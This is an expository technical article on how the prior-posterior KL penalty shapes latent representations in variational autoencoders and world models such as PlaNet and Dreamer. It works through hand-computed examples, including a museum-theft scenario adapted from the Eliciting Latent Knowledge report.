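# What the prior-posterior KL term does in learned latent world models

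## Latent world models and the bound they are trained on

A world model is a learned simulator inside an artificial agent. It uses the agent's past observations and actions to predict what will follow, so the agent can try out actions in the model before taking them in the world. A latent world model makes these predictions in a compact internal state instead of in raw camera pixels. The best-known examples are in PlaNet and Dreamer, agents that use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error to collect reward. During training, the model computes two probability distributions over each internal state, one before the next observation and one after it. The training objective penalizes the difference between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty's effect on the contents of the internal state is easy to misunderstand, partly because two different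 KL divergences appear in the mathematics and only one of them is the penalty.

### Partial sensors and hidden states

A single observation rarely shows everything that matters. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, tested PlaNet on tasks that included swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The camera does not follow the cart, which can roll out of view. An agent that reacted only to the current image would then have no information to act on. People routinely fill in what an image leaves out. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, gives the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air, from which any viewer infers a pool below the frame.

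The standard formal description is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the world's state changes with the agent's actions and the agent receives only observations that depend on that state. The agent can keep a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state given the history of observations and actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent with the right belief needs nothing else from its history to act optimally, but that computing the belief and the policy that goes with it is "wildly intractable". Bayes' rule gives the update after each action and observation, but it requires a transition model (how the state changes) and an observation model (what the agent observes in each state). In most practical settings, including that of *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026),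 the agent starts with neither model and has to learn both from experience.

A simple example is enough to define the terms. Someone comes home at six and wonders whether their flatmate is in. The only clue is whether the hall light is on.

- The *latent*, written z, is whether the flatmate is in or out. A latent is a variable inside the model that the data never contain and that the model has to infer.
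- The *prior* is the distribution over z before looking at the light. Say it gives 0.5 to "in".
- The *decoder* gives the probability of an observation x from the latent. Say the light is on with probability 0.9 if the flatmate is in, and 0.3 if the flatmate is out and forgot about it.
- The *exact posterior* is what Bayes' rule makes of that prior and that decoder once the light turns out to be on. "In and light on" has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, "out and light on" has 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and so "in" gets 0.45 out of 0.60, or 0.75.
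- The *encoder posterior*, written q, is a quick substitute for that calculation. In a world model it is a neural network that takes the observation and puts out a distribution over z directly. Training pushes it towards the exact posterior, but it can be off. An overconfident encoder might put 0.9 on "in".

"Exact" here means exact under the model's assumptions. If this flatmate always leaves the light on, 0.75 is a poor estimate of the true probability but still the exact posterior under the model.

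The example also simplifies by giving the latent a meaning from the start. PlaNet's latent is a list of 30 numbers with no assigned meanings. The encoder posterior is a distribution over those numbers, so turning it into a belief, which is a distribution over facts, takes further work and can fail.

### KL divergence, in nats

For two distributions q and p over the same latent, the KL divergence is

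```
KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_z q(z) · log [ q(z) / p(z) ]
```

This is the average extra cost of describing draws from q with a code made for p. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. For the flatmate, going from the prior (0.5, 0.5) to the exact posterior (0.75, 0.25) costs

```
0.75 · ln(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 · ln(0.25 / 0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats
```

or 0.19 bits. The light was a weak clue, and the number is small. Had it settled the matter completely, the cost would have been ln 2, which is 0.69 nats or one full bit.

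*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) stresses that the KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is also asymmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Swapping the prior and the posterior in the calculation above gives 0.144 instead of 0.131.

### The bound for a single observation

A good model gives high probability to what happens, so the natural objective is to maximise log p(x), the log-probability of the observation x. This is easy to compute when the latent z has two values, because p(x) is a sum of two terms. If the light was on and the model gave that a probability of 0.6, log p(x) is ln 0.6, or about −0.511. But with 30 continuous latents and a neural network decoder, the sum over z becomes an integral that can't be computed exactly in practice.

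The way round this is to maximise something that is computable and never exceeds log p(x). Here is the derivation, for any encoder posterior q that gives some probability to every latent value in play:

```
log p(x) = log Σ_z p(z) · p(x | z)

         = log Σ_z q(z | x) · [ p(z) · p(x | z) / q(z | x) ]

         ≥ Σ_z q(z | x) · log [ p(z) · p(x | z) / q(z | x) ]

         = E_q[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )
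```

The second line multiplies and divides by q, which turns the sum into an average over latents drawn from q. The third line uses Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. The last line splits the logarithm into two parts, where E_q is the average over draws from q. The result is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. Its first term rewards latents from which the decoder can reproduce the observation, and its second term is the penalty, the KL from encoder posterior to prior.

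Jensen's inequality shows that there is a gap without showing how large it is. To find that out, go back to the third line and factor the joint probability of latent and observation the other way round. Prior times decoder, p(z) · p(x | z), is the same number as p(x) · p(z | x), the probability of the observation times the exact posterior. Substituting this gives

```
ELBO = log p(x) − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x) )
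```

This is an equality, and *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives it without Jensen's inequality. The gap between the bound and the true log-probability is the KL divergence from the encoder posterior to the exact posterior. *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2025) states that this gap is zero if and only if the two distributions are identical.

### Why two KL divergences appear

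The KL to the prior measures how far the observation moved the model's distribution over the latent. It is a term in the training objective, and software can compute it. The KL to the exact posterior measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the one Bayes' rule gives. No one can compute it in a realistic model, because that would require p(x), which the bound exists to avoid computing. But for a fixed prior and decoder, it shrinks whenever the ELBO rises. The flatmate example is small enough to show both. Quantities below are in nats, except the probabilities in the first column.

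| Encoder's probability of "in", light on | Average log-probability of the light | KL to prior | ELBO | KL to exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, same as the prior | −0.655 | 0 | −0.655 | 0.144 |
| 0.75, the exact posterior | −0.380 | 0.131 | −0.511 | 0 |
| 0.90, overconfident | −0.215 | 0.368 | −0.583 | 0.072 |

The encoder that ignores the light pays no penalty and gets the worst score of the three. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, describe the KL to the prior as a regulariser that encourages the encoder posterior to stay close to the prior, and taken by itself the term does exactly that. Inside the full objective it has a different effect. With the prior and decoder held fixed, the best available encoder posterior is the one Bayes' rule prescribes, and the penalty is what stops the encoder from overshooting to 0.9 or beyond. So the plain ELBO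 does not reward an encoder for under-reacting to evidence. (This assumes that the two terms carry equal weight. Dreamer agents change the weighting through devices such as KL balancing and free bits.)

But training adjusts the prior and decoder together with the encoder, and the gap identity shows two ways for the ELBO to rise. The model can assign the data a higher probability, or the prior and decoder can shift so that their exact posterior is easier for the encoder to match. The second change can raise the ELBO even if it lowers log p(x) somewhat. Any pressure on what the latents represent must come through this joint adjustment, because Bayes' rule already determines the correct posterior for a given prior and decoder.

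### Sequences with actions

An agent's data are a sequence of observations x₁ to x_T, with actions a in between. The latent now has a time index, and the prior for zₜ depends on the previous latent and the previous action. In the flatmate example, messaging the flatmate to ask for bread shifts the prior towards "out" before anyone looks at the light.

The derivation goes through as before. The model's joint probability is a product over time steps, the encoder posterior is another such product, and the logarithm turns both into sums:

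```
log p(x₁ … x_T | a₁ … a_T)

   ≥ Σₜ { E_q[ log p(xₜ | zₜ) ]
          − E_q[ KL( q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ) ] }
```

The actions appear only to the right of the conditioning bar because the model predicts what follows from them, not the actions themselves. Rewards can be treated as extra observations. Each step has one reconstruction term and one KL term, and the KL is averaged over previous latents sampled from the encoder. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) presents reconstruction plus a KL to the dynamics prior as the common training pattern of modern world models.

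The gap identity also holds for sequences, where the exact posterior is over all the latents given all the observations. An encoder that uses only past and present observations (filtering) generally cannot match a posterior that also depends on later ones (smoothing), so even the best such encoder leaves a gap.

In sequence models, the word "prior" is also ambiguous. Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the distribution over zₜ given one particular previous state from the distribution over zₜ given the history of observations. The bound uses the first. The second is a belief, and computing it requires averaging over all the previous states consistent with the history. Suppose the belief at five o'clock is 0.75 that a flatmate is in. Over the next hour, a flatmate who is in stays in with probability 0.9,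 and one who is out comes back with probability 0.1. The model's prior probability of "in" at six o'clock is then 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which five o'clock state it starts from, while the belief is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

### From variational autoencoders to the recurrent state-space model

The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, is the one-step version of this approach. Their paper introduced the terms "probabilistic encoder" and "probabilistic decoder" and contains both KL divergences. According to Hafner and colleagues, two groups extended the approach to sequences in 2015. Krishnan and colleagues trained non-linear state-space models this way, and Chung and colleagues combined the sampled latents with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Chung's model fed its generated observations back into itself, however, so predicting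 ahead took a lot of computation.

PlaNet, in 2018, used a model that could run forward without generating any images. Its authors named it the *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM). The state at each step has two parts, a deterministic memory h and a sampled latent z:

```
memory update:       hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
prior:               zₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)
encoder posterior:   zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
decoder:             xₜ ~ p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
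```

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from". Names for the model's parts vary between papers. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024), which works with the third Dreamer agent, calls the prior the "dynamics predictor". *DreamingV2* (2022) groups the memory, prior and decoder as the generative model and calls the encoder the inference model. The generative model describes how the world produces observations, and the encoder infers the latent from an observation.

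Hafner and colleagues added the memory because a chain of purely random draws has trouble retaining information over many steps. They kept the random draws because a purely deterministic network cannot represent several possible futures. In their experiments the randomness mattered more than the memory, and the agent did not learn without it. They suggest this may be because the tasks look random to an agent that cannot see the full starting state.

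The current observation xₜ enters the equations only through the encoder. Hafner and colleagues designed the model this way so that everything it learns from its observations has to pass through the sampled latent. The KL term therefore penalizes incoming information, but only once. After information has entered z at one step, the memory can carry it to the next, where the prior and the encoder posterior both take hₜ as input. Information already available to both adds nothing to the difference between them.

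Murphy describes hₜ as serving as the belief just before the observation arrives. This is roughly right, but the network computes hₜ from sampled latents, so two passes over the same history can produce different values of hₜ.

### Training and imagination

During training, the encoder posterior supplies the latent that goes into the decoder and the next memory update. The model also computes the prior, and the KL term compares the two distributions. The decoder never receives a latent from the prior during training, so reconstruction errors do not correct the prior directly. The prior's only training signal is the KL term, which trains it to predict the encoder's posterior and also keeps the posterior from moving too far from the prior.

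During imagination the encoder has no observations to process, so the latents come from the prior. PlaNet's planner starts from a latent that the encoder supplies for the present moment, then runs forward on the prior alone for 12 steps. It does this for 1,000 candidate action sequences, adds up the predicted rewards for each, concentrates its search around the best 100 and repeats the cycle ten times. The agent then carries out the first action of the plan and replans at the next observation. Planning doesn't use the decoder. Imagined futures are useful only to the extent that latents from the prior resemble those the encoder would have produced, and the KL term trains the two to be similar.

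On most of six simulated control tasks, PlaNet nearly matched or beat D4PG, a strong agent without a world model, after 1,000 episodes of experience compared with D4PG's 100,000. Dreamer kept the RSSM but replaced the planner with a policy that learns from sequences the model generates. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) still builds on the RSSM but replaces the usual objective. Murphy reports that the newest Dreamer, the fourth version, instead uses a video diffusion model, a network that generates future frames by gradually removing noise. Results about the RSSM's penalty therefore apply to the earlier Dreamers and related models, but applying them to the fourth version would need further argument.

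### The question of unseen facts

The KL term penalizes the posterior, which uses the current observation, for differing from the prior, which does not. Does this penalty discourage a model from representing what it cannot observe?

There is a simple argument that the KL term discourages encoding facts that leave no trace in any observation. Encoding such a fact does nothing for the reconstruction term, and shifting the encoder posterior to represent it increases the KL term, so the loss is lower if the fact is left out. The same formula also supports a simple argument against this. The KL term penalizes only the difference between the prior and the posterior, so a guess they share adds nothing to it. If a past action made it likely that the flatmate went out for bread, the prior can already reflect that, and the posterior can keep the guess if nothing in the hall light contradicts it.

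Both arguments are sound within their limits, but they leave open a third possibility, that the objective neither encourages nor discourages representing facts with no observable consequences, and that something else determines whether a model represents them. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to inspect a trained model and find out what it represents as true, because the facts most worth asking about are often ones that no sensor records.

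## A guarded diamond and one camera: the penalty computed by hand

On one night in ten, a thief takes the diamond from a museum. One camera points at the case, and its picture has only two values, "diamond" and "empty". On safe nights the picture always shows the diamond. On half of the theft nights it shows an empty case, and on the other half it still shows the diamond, because the thief has faked the feed. (The example is a pared-down version of the vault story in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report about finding out what an AI system knows.)

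```
safe,    picture shows the diamond       0.90
stolen,  picture shows the diamond       0.05    (faked feed)
stolen,  picture shows an empty case     0.05
```

The picture therefore shows the diamond on 95% of nights and an empty case on 5%. The training data contain only the pictures.

### Three latents for the same pictures

The arithmetic is easier to follow if we flip the sign of the ELBO and minimize the result. The negative ELBO is the average of −log p(x | z), which we call the reconstruction loss, plus the average KL to the prior. We assume for now that every encoder follows Bayes' rule exactly.

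In one possible model, the latent represents whether the diamond was stolen. The prior probability of theft is 0.1. The decoder gives a picture of the diamond probability 1 if there was no theft and 0.5 if there was. When the picture shows the diamond, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of theft to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. When it shows an empty case, the probability of theft rises to 1.

Safe nights cost the decoder nothing, because it predicts the picture with certainty. After a theft the picture is a coin flip, which costs ln 2, so the average reconstruction cost is 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.069 nats. The KL takes one more step:

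```
diamond:   0.053 · ln(0.053 / 0.1) + 0.947 · ln(0.947 / 0.9)  =  0.015
empty:     1 · ln(1 / 0.1)                                    =  2.303

average:   0.95 · 0.015 + 0.05 · 2.303                        =  0.129
```

Another model could use the latent to copy the picture. The decoder then makes no errors, and the model pays only the KL from a certain posterior to a prior of 0.95 and 0.05:

```
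0.95 · ln(1 / 0.95) + 0.05 · ln(1 / 0.05)  =  0.049 + 0.150  =  0.199
```

A model could also use no latent and have its decoder assign the diamond picture probability 0.95 every night. Its loss is the same 0.199 nats, but all of it is now reconstruction loss, and the KL is zero.

| What the latent records | Reconstruction cost | KL | Total, KL weight 1 | Total, KL weight 2 | Total, KL weight 0.1 |
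|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the diamond was stolen | 0.069 | 0.129 | 0.199 | 0.328 | 0.082 |
| Which picture the camera shows | 0 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.397 | 0.020 |
| Nothing | 0.199 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.199 |

(The first row adds up before rounding.) At weight 1, which is the plain ELBO, the three models have the same score.

### Why the totals agree

The three models tie because their encoders are all exact. By the gap identity, the ELBO falls below log p(x) only if the encoder is inexact, so each model's average negative ELBO equals its average −log p(x). All three models also give the two pictures their true frequencies, which makes that average the entropy of the picture, 0.199 nats, regardless of any other property of the latent.

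Many more than three models therefore tie. Suppose the latent records a blown fuse, which happens on 3.7% of nights and always leaves the picture empty. On the remaining nights, the picture is empty by chance 1.36% of the time. This model also gives an empty picture on 5% of nights. Its reconstruction loss is 0.069 and its KL is 0.129, the same as for the theft model. It contains no thief, but nobody could distinguish it from the theft model using a year of camera footage.

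Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, give the general result. They call the reconstruction cost the distortion D and the average KL the rate R. Let H be the entropy of the data and I the mutual information between observation and latent, meaning the number of nats that knowing one saves, on average, in describing the other. Then

```
H − D  ≤  I  ≤  R,      and therefore      D + R  ≥  H
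```

The plain ELBO is −(D + R). With networks flexible enough to reach the bound, every model on the line D + R = H gets the same score, from a perfect copier to a model that ignores its latent. The theft example lies between these two. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses calculus to find many equally good optima, around which the objective is flat in some directions. One of these optima is posterior collapse, where the encoder posterior equals the prior and the latent carries no information about the observation.

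### Changing the weight

Many training schemes multiply the KL by a weight β. The total is then 0.069 + 0.129β for the theft latent, 0.199β for the copy, and still 0.199 for no latent. All three tie at β = 1. The copy has the lowest total below 1 and the model without a latent has the lowest above 1, so no weight makes the theft latent the sole minimum.

This isn't a quirk of the chosen numbers. For a weight above 1,

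```
D + βR  ≥  D + R  ≥  H,      with equality only if R = 0
```

and for a weight below 1, with observations that take discrete values, so that D cannot be negative,

```
D + βR  ≥  β(D + R)  ≥  βH,      with equality only if D = 0
```

A high weight on the KL term leaves the latent carrying no information, while a low weight favours a latent that determines what the camera shows over one that records only the cause of what it shows.

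The weight also changes what the encoder should report. The table kept the Bayes posterior in place, but with a fixed prior and decoder the encoder that minimises the weighted cost is

```
q(z | x)  ∝  p(z) · p(x | z)^(1/β)
```

At weight 0.1 the exponent is 10. The encoder has to treat one picture of the diamond as if ten independent cameras had shown it, and its probability of theft falls from 0.053 to about 0.0001. At weight 2 the picture counts as half a camera, and the probability is 0.073. The theft model's totals become 0.056 and 0.321, so the ranking does not change. An encoder trained at a weight other than 1 can therefore give badly wrong probabilities even if its latent has exactly the right meaning.

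Real networks switch in much the same way. Alemi and colleagues trained a model on images of handwritten digits with a powerful decoder, one that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and varied only the weight. Losses are in nats per image.

| KL weight | KL | Reconstruction cost | Sum | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | nearly pixel-perfect |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | the same digit in the same style |
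| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | the same digit, with details that vary |
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | unrelated to the input: an 8 came back as a 3 |

As the weight rises from 1.0 to 1.10, the latent loses its information, but the sum barely changes. At low weights, the sums are far worse than the theory allows, which Alemi and colleagues attribute mainly to priors too simple to match the encoder's codes. In the diamond example, the prior matches the codes exactly, so the sums are exactly equal.

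The weight written in the code isn't always the one that counts. Suppose the decoder predicts a picture with Gaussian noise of fixed variance σ². Its reconstruction cost is then the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Multiplying the whole objective by 2σ² gives

```
squared error  +  2σ² · KL
```

so a noisier decoder has a heavier KL penalty relative to its errors. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, use this form. Their network predicts an internal code for the hidden part of an image from the visible part. The posterior gets to look at the hidden part during training, and the KL term is there to stop it from simply passing the answer through. That would be the copying latent, at the low-weight end of the table.

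Researchers have worked out where collapse begins in simple models. Li and colleagues find that a model with Gaussian noise collapses once the decoder's variance exceeds the variance of the data in their most variable direction. On synthetic data where this threshold was 1, the measured KL reached zero at a decoder variance of 1 and stayed at zero for larger variances. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, studied a model with a linear encoder and decoder and found a KL weight beyond which no amount of data prevents collapse. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) finds that longer training does not help either, and that the best weight for generalising to new data equals the strength of the background noise. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) shows that a small enough weight always prevents collapse.

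### What the average KL consists of

A KL of 0.129 nats could mean that the picture carries a lot of information about the latent, or that the prior is poor. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, separate the two. Average the encoder posterior over all observations and call the result q(z). Then

```
average KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )  =  I(x ; z)  +  KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )
```

This follows because log[ q(z | x) / p(z) ] equals log[ q(z | x) / q(z) ] + log[ q(z) / p(z) ]. The average of the first term is the mutual information, and the average of the second is the mismatch between the averaged posterior and the prior.

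For the theft latent, the averaged posterior probability of "stolen" is 0.95 × 0.053 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.10. This equals the prior, so the mismatch is zero and all 0.129 nats should be mutual information. As a separate check, the entropy of the theft falls from 0.325 nats before anyone looks at the picture to an average of 0.196 afterwards, a drop of 0.129.

With a bad prior that puts the probability of theft at 0.5, the same encoder's average KL rises to 0.497. The mutual information is still 0.129 because the encoder has not changed. The other 0.368 is the KL from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.5). It carries no information about the observation and will disappear if the prior is trained.

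When the prior is fixed, the mismatch between it and the overall distribution of codes can be large. Hoffman and Johnson fitted variational autoencoders to handwritten digits with a standard Gaussian prior. With 2 latent dimensions, the average KL was 7.41 nats, of which only 0.21 was mismatch. With 20 dimensions, it was 20.2 nats, of which 9.53 was mismatch. The other 10.67 nats were mutual information between the image and the latent, close to the maximum of 11.0, the logarithm of the number of training images. The penalty had therefore hardly limited how much the latent recorded about each image.

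In a recurrent state-space model, the same algebra holds at each value of the memory h. The average KL is then the information the latent carries about the new observation given the memory, plus any remaining mismatch.

### A fact that no picture shows

The theft latent leaves one thing out, which is whether the thief faked the feed. Give the latent three values instead of two:

```
                        prior     after "diamond"     after "empty"
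safe                    0.90           0.947                0
stolen, feed faked      0.05           0.053                0
stolen, case in view    0.05           0                    1
```

The decoder can now reproduce the picture exactly, so the reconstruction loss is zero. When the picture shows the diamond, the probabilities of both remaining values grow by the same factor, 1 / 0.95, so the KL is ln(1 / 0.95) = 0.051. When the case is empty, the KL is ln 20 = 2.996. The average KL, weighted by the probability of each picture, is 0.199.

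These are the same two numbers as for the latent that copies the picture, so the two models have the same loss at every weight. This latent also separates a safe diamond from a stolen one behind a faked feed, a difference that no picture ever shows. Representing that difference doesn't increase the penalty, and it doesn't improve reconstruction because the decoder draws the same diamond either way.

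At the low weight of 0.1, the theft latent did not have the lowest loss because it left the picture uncertain after a theft. A latent that includes the hidden cause can still have the lowest loss at that weight if it also determines the picture.

The objective does penalize a change in belief that the picture does not support, whether toward suspicion or toward reassurance. Suppose the encoder sees the diamond and raises the probability of a faked feed to 0.5. The KL for that night rises from 0.051 to 0.857, and the reconstruction is no better. If the encoder instead rules out the faked feed and assigns probability 1 to the diamond being safe, the KL is ln(1 / 0.9), or 0.105, which is still more than the 0.051 from following Bayes' rule.

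"Penalized" is therefore the wrong word for the guess that a thief may have faked the feed. "Not rewarded" is right, and it has a consequence that is easy to miss. Replace the prior probabilities of "safe" and "feed faked", 0.90 and 0.05, with 0.45 and 0.50. Seeing the diamond still multiplies both by 1 / 0.95, and every cost stays the same. Training on these pictures gives the model no reason to drop the guess, and no reason to get the number right. (If a later observation exposes the theft, the number starts to matter.)

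Neither word means "hidden", which describes a fact that the model's state contains but the people inspecting the model cannot find. On a night with a faked feed, the decoder draws a diamond because it is trained to predict the camera image, which shows a diamond. The objective has no term that rewards concealment. It also has none that makes the latent readable, since swapping the labels of two latent values throughout the model doesn't change the score.

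Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove the general version of the free guess. The exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the probability of the data does not depend on the latent. The proof is one application of Bayes' rule. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and normalised, so the two are equal only when the likelihood is the same for every value of the latent. Suppose the model has another latent for whether the thief is left-handed, and no picture depends on it. The correct posterior for that latent is the prior, so the KL is zero and the "collapse" is correct inference.

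Their own example uses a variable that does matter. They take 5,000 data points from two well-separated clusters and fit a model with a two-valued latent and a very flexible decoder. One best-fitting solution assigns a latent value to each cluster. In another, with the same likelihood, both latent values produce the whole mixture, so the latent carries no information about the data. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) likewise treats collapse as a sign that the data do not determine the latent.

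Wang and colleagues propose to prevent this by building decoders in which different latent values always give different distributions over observations. This is a sensible fix for learning useful summaries of data, but it would also forbid the three-valued latent above, because "safe" and "feed faked" produce the same picture. A model built this way can't have a separate latent value for a fact that no sensor registers.

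### Why trained models leave latents unused

In theory, the tie at weight 1 leaves the choice of latent open, but training often produces a model that doesn't use its latent. Alemi and colleagues generated data from a two-valued latent with a 70/30 split, adding noise so that each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about it. A very flexible model trained on the plain ELBO reproduced the distribution of the data, but its KL was only 0.0002 nats. Dozens of random restarts gave essentially the same result. When the researchers trained the same model to reach a KL of 0.5 nats, it recovered the two groups, at about 70% and 30%. Such a target has to come from outside the data, and it doesn't always determine which latent the model learns. In the museum example, a target of 0.129 nats would fit either the blown fuse or the theft.

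The empty latent comes out ahead partly because it is the easiest to infer. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, treat the negative ELBO as the length of a message that describes the data by way of the latent. Any error in the encoder lengthens the message by the gap between the encoder's posterior and the exact one. For example, if the theft model's encoder leaves the probability of theft at 0.1 when it sees the diamond, instead of lowering it, the total rises from 0.199 to 0.216. When the latent is empty, the exact posterior is the prior, so the encoder has nothing to infer. So if a decoder can do equally well without the latent, even a small encoder error makes using the latent the worse option.

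Chen and colleagues conclude that the decoder will model whatever it can by itself, and only the remainder will go into the latent. They therefore use a decoder that predicts each pixel from a small window of neighbouring pixels, which is enough for texture but not for the shape of an object, so the latent has to carry the shape. By the same reasoning, the sampled latent in a recurrent state-space model should carry mostly what the memory does not already supply to the decoder.

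The problem persists ten years later. In *λ-VAE*, Demisse (2026) trained two models on small colour photographs, each with 512 latent dimensions and a decoder that predicts pixels one at a time. The standard model scored 3.518 bits per dimension and a modified one scored 3.494. The standard model had 378 collapsed latent dimensions and the modified one had none. The scores are not exactly comparable, because the modified training computes the KL for a noisier latent than the decoder receives. Still, the 0.024-bit difference does not reveal that most of the standard model's latent dimensions had collapsed.

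Demisse also describes how a dimension stops being used during training. As its noise grows, the decoder gets less information from it, and the gradient that would keep it in use shrinks. With a strong decoder, this gradient shrinks faster than the pull of the KL term does. The noise then grows further, until the dimension matches the prior and stays there.

Latents can go unused even without a KL term, although many proposed remedies blame that term. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) studied a linear model simple enough to compute log p(x) exactly. Maximising log p(x) directly, with no encoder or KL penalty, can get stuck at solutions with unused latents if the assumed observation noise is too large, because the model explains variation in the data as noise. Switching to the ELBO adds no further solutions of this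 kind where training gets stuck. If the linear model also learns the noise level, training can escape these solutions.

In deeper networks, training itself can cause posterior collapse. *The Usual Suspects?* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2019) separates several conditions that are all called by that name. Some latent dimensions are superfluous and should match the prior. In other cases, the KL weight or the fixed decoder noise is too high, or the decoder is strong enough to do without the latent. A decoder that learns a separate noise level for each point can also fit one data point with unlimited precision and everything else badly. All of these are properties of the best solution under the given objective. In the remaining condition, training gets stuck at a solution with an empty latent although a much better one exists. Dai and colleagues prove that even a tiny non-linearity in the decoder can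 create such a trap.

Their experiments suggest how it arises in practice. Deeper autoencoders reconstructed their inputs less accurately, even with no KL term in the objective. A decoder that learns its own noise level has to raise it to account for these errors, and high noise has the same effect as a heavy KL weight. Poor reconstruction is therefore the initial cause, and the KL term then empties the latent.

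## Dreamer: how the penalty is weighted in practice

With equal weights on reconstruction and KL, the museum objective scored a latent for the theft, a latent for the picture and no latent at all equally. PlaNet and the Dreamer agents use different weightings, chosen to produce models that predict well. These weightings affect how much the encoder records, how accurate the prior becomes, and whether we can interpret either the prior or the posterior literally as probabilities.

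### PlaNet: full weight and three free nats

In PlaNet, Hafner and colleagues kept the KL at its full weight but allowed 3 "free nats" (also known as *free bits*). They clipped the KL loss from below at 3 nats. The clipped loss is constant and has no gradient, so the penalty affects training only when the KL exceeds 3 nats.

PlaNet's decoder assumes Gaussian noise of variance 1 on every colour value of a 64 × 64 image, so at full weight one nat of KL counts as much as 2 units of squared error. Suppose a single pixel flickers at random between black and white, with colour values from 0 to 1. If the decoder has no information about the flicker, its best prediction is grey, which gives a squared error of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and adds 0.375 nats to the loss. Recording the pixel's state instead adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of KL. Once the free allowance is used up, the objective therefore favours leaving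 the flicker out. If two pixels flicker together, predicting grey adds 0.75 nats, while recording their shared state still adds only 0.693, so the objective favours recording it. If the single pixel is a warning lamp, its importance affects the objective only to the extent that the lamp helps predict rewards, which the model also has to do.

Hafner and colleagues also saw a problem with how the KL trains the prior. The ELBO compares the prior with the encoder posterior one step ahead, but PlaNet's planner runs the prior for 12 steps on its own output. A perfect one-step prior would also be perfect over 12 steps. With limited capacity, however, the network that predicts best at one step need not be the one that predicts best at twelve. Their remedy, *latent overshooting*, starts from an encoder latent d steps in the past, runs the prior forward without observations, and compares the result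 with the encoder posterior for the present:

```
(1/D) · Σ_d  β_d · E[ KL( q(zₜ)  ‖  p(zₜ after d prior steps) ) ],     d = 1 … D
```

PlaNet's latent overshooting blocks the gradient into the posterior for predictions more than one step ahead. This moves the long-range predictions towards the posterior, which is based on more observations, without moving the posterior towards them. The final PlaNet agent did not use overshooting, but DreamerV2 used a similar one-way gradient two years later.

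### DreamerV2: categorical latents and KL balancing

The first Dreamer, introduced in *Dream to Control* (2019), made the agent more dependent on its prior. It trains the policy by backpropagating gradients of the predicted returns through the imagined states, so errors in the prior directly affect the policy's training.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the DreamerV2 paper, replaced the Gaussian latent with categorical variables. There are 32 of them, with 32 classes each, and a sample picks one class per variable. Picking a class has no useful derivative, so the training uses straight-through gradients: the forward pass uses the sampled class, and the backward pass treats it as if it were the vector of probabilities. The latent can now carry at most

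```
32 · ln 32  =  110.9 nats  =  160 bits
```

per step. A Gaussian latent has no such ceiling, because it can always store more by shrinking its noise.

DreamerV2 also introduced *KL balancing*. The KL between posterior and prior can shrink because the prior gets better at predicting the posterior, or because the posterior retreats towards the prior. Early in training the prior is poor, and a retreat towards it throws away information from the image. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), which describes a later variant without pixel reconstruction, the purpose of balancing was to encourage an accurate prior over time. The method splits the KL in two:

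```
α · KL( sg(q) ‖ p )   +   (1 − α) · KL( q ‖ sg(p) )
```

Here sg stands for *stop-gradient*, which treats the value inside the brackets as a constant when computing derivatives. Both KLs have the same value, so their weighted sum equals the ordinary KL for any α, and α changes only the gradients. With α at 0.8, the term that moves the prior towards the posterior has four times the weight of the term that moves the posterior towards the prior.

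The DreamerV2 paper tests categorical latents and KL balancing on Atari games by removing one at a time. It compares learning curves from two random seeds, made with a slightly earlier version of the agent, and reports that the two changes each "substantially improve performance across many of the tasks". The comparison measures game scores, so it does not show what the latents encode with and without balancing.

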